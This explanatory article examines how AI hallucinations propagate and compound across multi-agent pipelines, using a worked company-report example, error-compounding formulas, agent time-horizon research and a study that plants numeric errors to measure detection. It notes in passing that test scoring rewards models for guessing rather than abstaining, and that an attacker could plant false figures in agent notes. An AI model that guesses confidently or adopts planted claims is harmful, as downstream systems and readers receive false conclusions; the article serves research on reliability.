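# How AI hallucinations spread between connected systems and compound downstream

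## What it means for a hallucination to pass from one system to another

A hallucination is a plausible model output that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions an early, well-known case in which lawyers were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research that contained invented court cases they believed were real. That error passed one step, from a program to a person. Today a model's output often goes to another program, which may act on it or pass it on before any person sees it.

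### Models, agents and pipelines

A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then adjust its behaviour in a second stage (post-training). It answers questions using what it absorbed in training and its context, which is the text in its current input. An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task by taking steps, using tools or exchanging messages. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of models or agents in which each works on the output of those before it. A handoff is the point at which one system's output becomes another's input. A downstream consumer is any model, program, record or person that uses an AI output as input.

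In a hypothetical pipeline that writes reports on companies, a research agent reads an annual filing that shows revenue of €480 million and an operating profit of €48 million. It gets the profit right but swaps two digits in the revenue, giving it as €408 million. An analyst agent divides profit by revenue and gets a margin of 11.8% instead of the true 10%. The margin was 11% the year before, so a writer agent reports that profitability is improving, when it has in fact declined. Only the research agent misread anything, but an editor agent checks the draft and approves it because the numbers agree with one another.

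The research agent in this example uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and adds them to the model's input for it to use in its answer. RAG does not guarantee that the answer will be faithful to those documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which describes work at the company Vectara, notes that models still contradict relevant material in their context. Agents may also have a memory, made up of notes, logs or records that an agent stores outside its context and loads again later. Writing to memory changes the model's future inputs but not the model itself.

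### Two ways for a claim to be wrong

A sentence can be partly right. "Revenue was €408 million and operating profit was €48 million" contains one false statement and one true one, and a single verdict on the sentence would not show which is which. Researchers therefore often split text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) uses atomic claims to follow what happens from agent to agent, since a later agent may keep, soften, correct or strengthen each one.

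*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors in groups of agents, distinguishes two ways an atomic claim can fail. A factuality error is a claim that contradicts the external reference the task specifies, such as a set of verified answers. A faithfulness error is a claim that the agent's evidence contradicts or does not support, when the task requires the agent to stick to that evidence or the agent attributes the claim to it. The evidence includes the task's instructions, messages from earlier agents, tool outputs and retrieved documents.

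The swapped digits are both a factuality error and a faithfulness error, because €408 million is neither the company's revenue nor the figure in the filing. But either error can occur without the other. If the filing itself contained a misprint and the research agent copied it exactly, the claim would be false but faithful. If the agent wrote "according to the filing, the company has 3,000 employees", and this was true but appeared nowhere in the filing, that would be a faithfulness error without a factuality error. The difference matters at every handoff, because an agent that can see only its own inputs can check whether a claim is faithful to them, but not whether the inputs are true.

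Many papers also use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". Jamshidi and colleagues, for instance, call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input and extrinsic if it lacks support in external evidence. These terms only partly match the distinction between faithfulness and factuality, because a claim that the input neither supports nor contradicts is unfaithful but not intrinsic.

### Why models still hallucinate, and how often

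In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper explains such errors separately for each stage of training.

Pretraining fits a model to the statistics of text. Some facts, such as spelling, follow patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays do not. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a correct statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the valid training text and half are random members of E, and they count the model as judging a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. They then prove that

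err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of errors in what the model generates, err_iiv is the share of is-it-valid judgements it gets wrong, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small as well, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will generate wrong ones, at about twice the rate at which it misjudges them. A related bound is easier to picture: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. All this assumes training text without errors. Real training text contains some, and the authors expect error rates to be higher still.

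A model can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but models often answer anyway because of how they are tested. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model to do well on these tests teach it to guess. The proposed remedy is to change how the main tests are scored.

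*AA-Omniscience*, from the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis (2025), tests factual recall and penalises guessing. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer scores +1, an incorrect one −1 and an abstention 0, so a guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining only if p is above one half. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, rather than among all responses.

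On the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 therefore gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but a pipeline that sent it these questions would also receive more than four times as many false ones. The questions are hard, partly because the firm removed those that had become too easy, so these figures don't represent error rates in everyday work.

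The same tradeoff appears between versions of a single model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, when answering factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic also reported that the newer version gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and that its net score is slightly lower.

When a model writes code, it often names packages, which are ready-made components for a computer to download. Some of these packages don't exist, but software can still act on their names directly. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models, with about 40,000 generations each, and found that invented packages made up between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions. None of the five is now its maker's strongest model, but the best of them did no better than GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in an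 earlier study, at 3.59%. The ranking also depends on the denominator, because GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate of the five when invented packages are counted per response, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

Both of these tests measure factuality. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, reports a somewhat older figure for faithfulness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on its test of whether long answers stay grounded in the documents provided with the question.

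### How an output becomes an input

An output can reach another system through at least six channels: a message, a summary, a tool result, a stored memory, a published page, and training data.

The simplest way for a hallucination to pass between systems is in a message. The research agent sends "revenue: €408 million" and the analyst agent reads it. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues build, each agent receives the original request and the outputs of all earlier agents, so a false claim from the first agent remains in the input at every later step. A summary is a message that leaves some things out. Agents also summarize their own work when a long session outgrows their context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each such summary can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed.

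A tool result is what an agent gets back when it runs a search, a calculation or a database query. Some tools contain a language model, so their results are model outputs, though they may arrive in the same format as results from a database.

The remaining channels can carry a claim over longer periods. An agent may save the €408 million figure to memory and load it for next year's report. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can now keep notes from one context to the next and search its earlier contexts, so it doesn't have to repeatedly compress everything into one summary. This is a sensible way to reduce the loss of detail, but wrong details presumably survive just as well as right ones. If the company report is published on the web, an unrelated research agent can retrieve it as a source. If a developer collects that page for pretraining, the claim becomes part of the text a later model is trained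 on, along with the errors and half-truths that Kalai and colleagues say any such corpus contains.

### When a downstream system adopts a claim

A false claim can sit in an agent's context and do no harm, because the agent may ignore it or notice that it is wrong. Whether an error has passed from one system to another therefore depends on what the receiving system does with it. Xie and colleagues define an agent as adopting a false claim when the claim becomes a commitment of its output or a premise on which the output depends, "rather than a surface repetition".

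Xie and colleagues describe two ways an agent can adopt a claim *m*. The first is direct entailment, where the agent's output logically implies *m*. For example, if *m* is the false claim that a program requires pandas-v2, an output that lists "pandas-v2" as the program's dependency entails *m*. The second is implicit reliance, where the conclusion or action in the output would no longer hold if *m* were removed from the agent's context or negated there. They record adoption as a variable that is 1 if a given agent has adopted *m* in a given round and 0 if it has not, and they build their model of how errors spread through groups on that variable.

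If the analyst agent writes "on revenue of €408 million, the margin was 11.8%", it adopts the false revenue by direct entailment. If it writes only "the margin was 11.8%", it adopts the same claim by implicit reliance, and a search of its output for "408" would find nothing. The definition covers actions as well as statements, so the editor agent adopts a false claim by approving a report that depends on it.

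The writer agent is a harder case if the analyst passes on only the margin. The false revenue figure is then not in the writer's context, so there is nothing to remove or negate. The writer has adopted a second false claim, the margin, which was derived from the revenue figure, but it has not adopted the revenue figure itself. Anyone who tracks a single claim through a pipeline will lose sight of the error at this point unless they also track what other agents derived from that claim. The removal test also can't be applied to a claim that a model absorbed in pretraining, because the claim is nowhere in the model's context.

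Some other cases also put pressure on the definition.

A true claim can become false when it loses a qualification. Suppose a research agent correctly reports that revenue grew 5% at constant exchange rates, and an analyst agent shortens this to "revenue grew 5%". The shortened claim is false, because reported revenue grew 1%. The analyst agent has made a new error, which is unfaithful to its input as well as false. This is not propagation, because the research agent passed on no false claim. Propagation begins only if the writer agent adopts the error. This classification seems right, though it means that a pipeline can turn a true statement into a false report even though no agent adopted a falsehood at the handoff where the error began.

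An agent may quote a false claim in order to reject it. "The research notes give revenue as €408 million, but the filing shows €480 million" contains the false figure but does not adopt it. Xie and colleagues exclude explicitly rejected or negated mentions from the count in their controlled experiments. A program that only searched for the false figure would count this correction as a further spread of the error. A count can also miss an error that did spread, because an editor agent might remark that the revenue looks wrong but still approve the 11.8% margin, which relies on that revenue figure.

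An agent can adopt a falsehood by reasoning correctly from it. The analyst correctly divides 48 by 408 to get 11.8%, but the revenue figure is false, so the margin is wrong for the company, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. The definition rightly counts this as adoption, since an error has passed from one agent's output into another's conclusions without anyone repeating it. The verdict is less clear when the conclusion happens to be true. If the analyst writes only that the margin is above 5%, the statement still holds when the revenue is corrected, but it has no support when the revenue is deleted. Whether this counts as adoption depends on whether "invalidated" means "made false" or "left without support", and Xie and colleagues' wording allows either reading. The second is arguably better for reliability, because a conclusion that is right by luck may not stay right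 when the numbers change.

*A falsehood that somebody planted.* An attacker, or a researcher running an experiment, might write €408 million into the notes on purpose. This is not a hallucination, since no model made the mistake, but the definition of adoption does not depend on where *m* came from, and the analyst agent would still divide by the false figure. Xie and colleagues use one framework for errors that arise inside a system and errors that come from outside. Many experiments on the spread of errors plant falsehoods so that the researcher knows which claim to look for at each step. Such experiments can show how readily agents take up a false claim, but not how often a model would have produced it unprompted. An attacker who can choose the wording and the point of entry may well pick ones that spread better than an ordinary error.

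## How errors compound along a chain of steps

Compounding means that a task becomes more likely to fail as it gains steps that can each go wrong. Suppose that each of the four agents in the company-report pipeline makes a mistake in 5% of its runs. One can ask how often the pipeline completes a report with no mistakes. One can also ask whether a particular mistake, such as the swapped digits in the revenue, is still in the finished report, and how many other false statements it has produced by then. Discussions of "error accumulation" often treat these three questions as one, but each has its own formula, and a pipeline can do well on one and badly on another.

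### Clean runs, surviving errors and their offspring

Call a run clean if no step in it goes wrong. Let p be the chance that a step goes wrong when everything before it was right. The first step then succeeds with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p)², and all n steps with probability

P(clean run) = (1 − p)^n

so the chance that at least one step fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5% error per step, four agents produce a clean run 81% of the time, and twenty agents only about 36% of the time. Now add a boundary check at each handoff, which verifies an output before the next system uses it. If these checks repair 80% of errors and introduce none of their own, only 1% of steps pass an error on, and the figure for twenty steps rises to about 82%.

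| Error per step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 36% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that the chance of an error-free run falls to s after ln(s) / ln(1 − p) steps. It falls to 50% after about 14 steps at a 5% error rate, 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look like a small gain on a test of single questions, but it lets a system handle tasks ten times as long.

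Users often don't need every step to be free of errors, because a later agent may correct a mistake. If each later step corrects a given error with probability c, the error survives k further steps with probability (1 − c)^k. The chance that it survives four further steps is 41% when c is 20%, and 6% when c is 50%. In practice, c varies with the error. The editor agent might catch most misspelt names, but it checks only whether the figures agree with one another, so its c for the swapped digits is close to zero.

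An error can also vanish from the text and leave its consequences behind, as the false revenue does if the report prints only the margin. A branching process is a simple way to count those consequences. Suppose that agents derive, on average, m false claims from each false claim at the next stage, then m more from each of those, and so on. Over four further stages the expected total, including the original error, is

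1 + m + m² + m³ + m⁴

which is about 13 for m = 1.5 and about 1.9 for m = 0.5. Both values of m are illustrative. When m is above 1 the pipeline amplifies error, meaning that the amount of error rises as work passes through. When m is below 1 the pipeline attenuates it, and the expected total stays under 1/(1 − m) however many stages follow. A check that stops a share c of the derived claims changes m to m(1 − c), so at m = 1.5 checks have to stop just over a third of them to tip the process from growth to decline. Stopping 40% would cut the expected total from 13 to about 4. These are averages, and individual errors can differ a lot from them. If the number of derived claims follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, 22% of errors have no offspring at all, while a few have far more than 13.

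### The argument that errors must diverge

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the clean-run formula to argue against autoregressive models. Most language models are of this kind. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which disputes the argument, illustrates it with a 1% chance of error per token. A 100-token text would then be right only about 37% of the time, and that chance would fall exponentially towards zero as texts got longer. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) attributes to LeCun and others the related view that autoregressive models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes".

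The arithmetic is correct, but it describes real systems only if errors are independent, their rate is constant, no later step repairs them, and any single error ruins the result.

Errors at different steps are often not independent, and sometimes this leaves more runs free of mistakes. Suppose half of all reports are easy and never cause a mistake, while the other half cause one at 10% of steps. The average error rate is 5%, but 56% of twenty-step runs are clean, compared with 36% if every step had the same 5% chance of error, because the mistakes bunch together in the hard reports. Different models also tend to make mistakes on the same questions. These correlated errors can bunch failures in a similar way, but they also make agreement between models less informative.

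The case against a constant rate is that most tokens are easy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* separates k key tokens, with error rate e_key, from the remaining n − k, whose error rate e_non is much lower because grammar and context constrain them. If errors are independent within each group, the chance of a clean text is

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If ten tokens in a hundred are key, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong while the rest have none, the text is right 90% of the time, compared with 37% if all hundred had that error rate. But if key tokens make up a fixed share of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. The reply works fully only if the share of key tokens shrinks as texts get longer and the other tokens are almost never wrong. That may be true of a long story but seems unlikely for a table of figures.

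A constant error rate works better for whole steps in an agent's task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared how well three shapes of decline fit data from 10,664 agent runs. Geometric decay, which a constant error rate produces, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance fell more abruptly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length before failing.

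The premise that nothing repairs an error is the weakest of the four. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds it into a formal version of the argument by measuring an output's distance from the right answer in a way that later tokens can never reduce. That measure suits an output in which every token counts, but not a report that gives the wrong revenue and corrects it two lines later, which most readers would accept. *Beyond Exponential Decay* notes that models now routinely correct themselves partway through an answer.

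Even a modest chance of recovery changes the mathematics. Let work that is right go wrong with probability p at each step, and let work that is wrong come right with probability c. Starting from correct work, the chance that it is wrong after n steps is

p/(p + c) × [1 − (1 − p − c)^n]

With p at 5% and c at 20%, the share of wrong outputs levels off at 20%. After twenty steps, only 36% of runs have had no errors at any step, but about 80% of outputs are right. After a thousand steps, almost every run has had an error, but the share of right outputs is still about 80%. If c is only 1%, about 17% of outputs are right in the long run, which can be too low to be useful. A boundary check that gets a single chance to catch each error lowers p, which slows the decline but does not make it level off.

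Whether one error ruins the result depends on the task. One wrong character can break a password, but a report can survive a clumsy adjective. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* allows for this by counting an imperfect output as acceptable if it falls within a tolerance. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) considers the total amount of error. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, where a model continues correct text, and use, where it continues its own. If ε is the average error per step when the preceding text is what an ideal writer would have produced, the total error over T steps is between εT, if errors don't accumulate, and εT² in the worst case. With a 5% error rate and twenty steps, that is between 1 and 20 mistakes. The total error therefore grows at most quadratically with the number of steps, while the chance of a perfect result falls exponentially.

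LeCun's conclusion therefore holds for long tasks in which a single error ruins the result and nothing catches it. Such tasks exist, and some pipelines come close to them, but the conclusion does not follow from token-by-token generation alone.

### Whether agents have a half-life

The best-known attempt to fit this kind of formula to real agents uses data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) orders tasks by how long they take people, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon.

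Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T50), where T50 is the 50% horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Ord's rationale is the same as for the clean-run formula, with minutes in place of steps. A long task contains many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

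The half-life model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, and that the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original data, the 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord thought was close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a larger gap than the half-life model predicts. People did not fit the half-life model well either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them about 6% success at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the graph might have mixed people of different ability.

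Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), where k = 1 gives a constant failure rate and k below 1 gives one that falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6 for agents, and was 0.37 for people. The difference matters most where users need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant rate implies 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies it only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

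If agents became less likely to fail as a task went on, that would be evidence against errors building up within the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve cannot establish that they do. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder per minute than others. The long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the easier kind, so average success falls more slowly with length than a single rate would predict. The failure rate then appears to decline even though it never changes within any task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

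Zhao's alternative is to compare how often an agent completes a task twice from scratch with how often it completes one task of the same kind that is twice as long. This gives some evidence of whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. If the risk is constant, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing one two-hour task. If the risk falls as a task goes on, the two short runs are riskier than the long one, and if it rises, they are safer.

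On METR's published runs, Zhao found no model for which this comparison showed a declining failure rate. For all five frontier models in METR's older data release, pairs of runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, only five frontier models allowed that comparison, and three of them pointed to a rising rate. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten frontier models pointed to a rising rate. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. A rising rate could mean that mistakes compound within a task, or it may simply mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need. Telling these apart would take runs of the same task at several lengths. For now, the half-life is a reasonable rule of thumb near the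 50% horizon but a poor guide to how long an agent can work with 99% reliability.

### Errors that breed errors inside one model

Experiments that control what is in a model's context can test more directly whether one error causes another. The classic example is *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023). It used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, that a model would struggle to answer without working through several steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nevertheless began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When that answer was wrong, the explanation that always followed had to support a falsehood. GPT-4, for instance, denied that 9677 is prime and then explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

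The researchers then asked the same model about its false supporting claim in a new session. GPT-3.5 identified 67% of its own false claims as incorrect, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA2-70B-chat 94%. So the models produced most of these claims because a wrong answer was already in their context, not because they lacked the knowledge. Asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors on the original questions, but both models still failed on more than half of the questions that combined three problems.

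These models are now old, and the questions were chosen to produce the effect. But *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* found something similar in arithmetic, where models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when the earlier digits in their context were correct. One explanation it offers is that a model's output tends to match the text before it, so mistakes in the context make further mistakes more likely.

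Sinha and colleagues tested this on a longer task that needed almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have a better than even chance of completing 68 turns without an error, but for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, that chance fell below 50% within 15 turns.

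One possible reason is that models get worse as their context grows, whatever it contains. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong, so the measure did not count old mistakes again. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long histories that were correct, and the largest were nearly perfect on them, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes.

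Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their training rewards success at the task instead of a likely continuation, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context. Their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. For models without thinking, showing only the most recent turns also helped, while telling them to check earlier totals had mixed results. The checks used up context, and models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

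This is good evidence that self-conditioning is real but not inevitable. It is less clear how much of it remains in agents' ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic tests and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how errors compound. If the error rate with a correct history is q, and each earlier error adds an amount c to it, then the error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1). The paper does not fit the formula to data, and the formula breaks down once the predicted rates approach 1, but it helps to separate the chance of a clean run from the number of errors caused by earlier ones. If q is 1% and c is 10 percentage points,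 the average error rate rises to about 6% by step 20, and the expected number of errors over the twenty steps is 0.57 instead of 0.20. The chance of a clean run is still 82%, exactly as it would be without self-conditioning, because a run has to contain one error before that error can cause another. However, the runs that go wrong contain about three errors each instead of one.

### A million steps without an error

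*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes using a fairly small model to complete a task in which a single mistake counts as failure. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a model working alone would make about a thousand mistakes.

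Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a separate call to the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system asks for the same move several times, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer (which is the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

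1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

With p at 0.1% and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion decisions, and the whole puzzle is solved correctly 99.9% of the time. With p at 1%, a lead of three votes would give only about a 34% chance of success, but a lead of four would give 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long chains can be reliable with a small lead. The researchers used k = 3, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

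This is consistent with the clean-run formula. Errors in MAKER are still fatal and later steps don't repair them, so it succeeds by making p extremely small. Several features of the task made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The work divided into tiny steps of similar difficulty, and the error rate did not rise noticeably as they added disks. The position of the disks contained almost all the information a step needed, so each call could omit the history that causes self-conditioning. Every step had one correct answer in a fixed format, which made votes easy to count. The researchers could also check a sample of steps in advance to estimate p and choose k.

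The errors also had to differ from one vote to the next. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1 mini got no step wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted instead of trying to repair them, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Voting helped much less on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where a majority vote at each turn improved Gemma3 12B only slightly. A plausible reason is that all the votes shared one history, including its mistakes, so they tended to be wrong together.

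*LEAD* (2026) uses the same isolation of steps as a baseline on two puzzles, the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and describes it as a way to stop errors from accumulating through the context. But a model given only the current position cannot detect that an earlier step produced the wrong position, so it can only choose a sensible next move from there.

The company report has few of the puzzle's advantages. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, an analyst may need facts from several earlier steps, and two good paragraphs rarely match word for word. Voting could still help with the swapped digits, since several independent readings of the filing would probably agree on €480 million. It would not help the analyst agent, because that agent receives only the wrong figure of €408 million, and ten copies of it could all divide 48 by 408 and agree on the wrong margin of 11.8%.

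## How a false claim becomes harder to detect as it is reworked

The false revenue figure changes form at every handoff in the company-report pipeline, and each change adds to the work of finding it.

A person or program checking the research agent's version, "revenue was €408 million", can refute it with one comparison, because the filing gives revenue as €480 million. The analyst agent's version, "the operating margin was 11.8%", may not match any line in the filing, so the checker has to work out which two figures went into it, look up both and redo the division. The writer agent's version, "profitability is improving", contains no number, so the checker has to decide which measure and years it refers to, then recalculate the margin for each year. The editor agent adds only its approval, and checking that means checking the whole report.

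Someone with the filing could still do all of these checks. But the handoffs remove the link between a conclusion and the figures behind it, and often access to the filing as well. The editor agent has neither, so it can only check whether the report is internally consistent, which it is.

A vaguer claim is also more likely to remain true when the figures behind it are wrong. If the research agent had misread the revenue as €450 million, the analyst would have calculated a margin of 10.7%, and the writer would have reported, correctly, that profitability had fallen from the previous year's 11%. Rewording can therefore hide an error or make it harmless, and researchers who count undetected errors need to distinguish between these cases.

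### Detection along a four-agent pipeline

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline much like this one and measured detection at each stage. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each later agent received only the text the previous one passed on. The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 expert-answered questions about real filings, and 140 of them produced usable numbers.

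After the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three numbers in its output for each question, planting 346 errors in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Swapping digits to turn €480 million into €408 million is a change of exactly 15%, the minimum for large numbers.

Two detectors then examined the text at every stage. One, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had to pick out suspicious claims without seeing the correct answers. The other was a program that compared numbers with the reference answers, the supporting evidence and the researcher's output from before the errors were added.

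| Text examined | GPT-4o | Number matching | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final text | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final text, 82 of the errors (23.7%) escaped both detectors. Most of the decline in detection came at the first two handoffs. The reviewer made little difference, probably because it edited the text without turning it into anything new.

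Singh and Pawar describe errors becoming harder to detect as they move through four states: raw fact, derived computation, narrative and invisible. They put the chance that an error escapes detection at 24.6% at the first boundary between states, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. They treat the sequence as a first-order Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state, so the chance that an error survives the whole pipeline is the product of the three.

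### What the percentages measure

That product is about 10.6%, well below 23.7%, but the two figures come from different experiments. The 23.7% comes from a run with no checks, in which all the agents were GPT-4o-mini. The escape probabilities come from a run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, part of a comparison of early and late checks, in which a number-matching program checked the text at each of the three handoffs. Each escape probability is the share of all 346 errors that the check at one handoff failed to flag.

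The predicted share of errors that would slip past all three checks was 10.6%. The measured share was 23.1%, more than twice as high, and its closeness to 23.7% is a coincidence. 16.2% of errors were still in the final report of the checked run.

The prediction fails because multiplying the miss rates assumes that the second check catches errors the first one missed as often as it catches any others. The first check flagged 261 errors and missed 85. The other two checks caught five of those 85, bringing the total to 266. That is a catch rate of 6%, where the model predicts 57%. The first check had already flagged nearly every error that the second one flagged, but the analyst agent had passed them on anyway.

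Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to reformatted numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" rewritten as "71.2B", which the checks fail to match. But the miss rates already include those failures, so reformatting can explain the gap only if the same errors get past one check after another, and the formula assumes that this doesn't happen.

Most of the 89.3% counted as "escapes" at the third check were errors that had already disappeared from the text. In the checked run, only 24.6% of the 346 planted numbers were still in the writer's text. The third check flagged 10.7% of the original 346, which is roughly 43% of those that remained. The 89.3% figure therefore doesn't support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that almost 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative.

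The same problem may affect the 23.7% figure. When the Gemini pipeline ran without checks, 39% of the planted numbers had disappeared by the final report. Singh and Pawar don't give the equivalent figure for the first experiment, but if something similar happened there, some of the errors counted as "undetected" were absent from the final report. Searching for the planted number can also undercount errors, because it can't find those that survive only as a margin or a trend. The number of finished reports that would have misled a reader is therefore unknown.

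### Whether an error's history matters

The study also allows a direct test of the Markov assumption, because it reports detection results at all four stages for most of the errors. In the writer's prose, 263 of these errors were caught by at least one detector. Of those, 250 had also been caught in the analyst's calculations, and the detectors missed only two of them at the final stage. The other 13 had been missed in the calculations, and 11 of them were missed again at the final stage. If only the current state mattered, the detectors would have missed about the same share of each group. The second group is small, but the difference is far too large to put down to chance.

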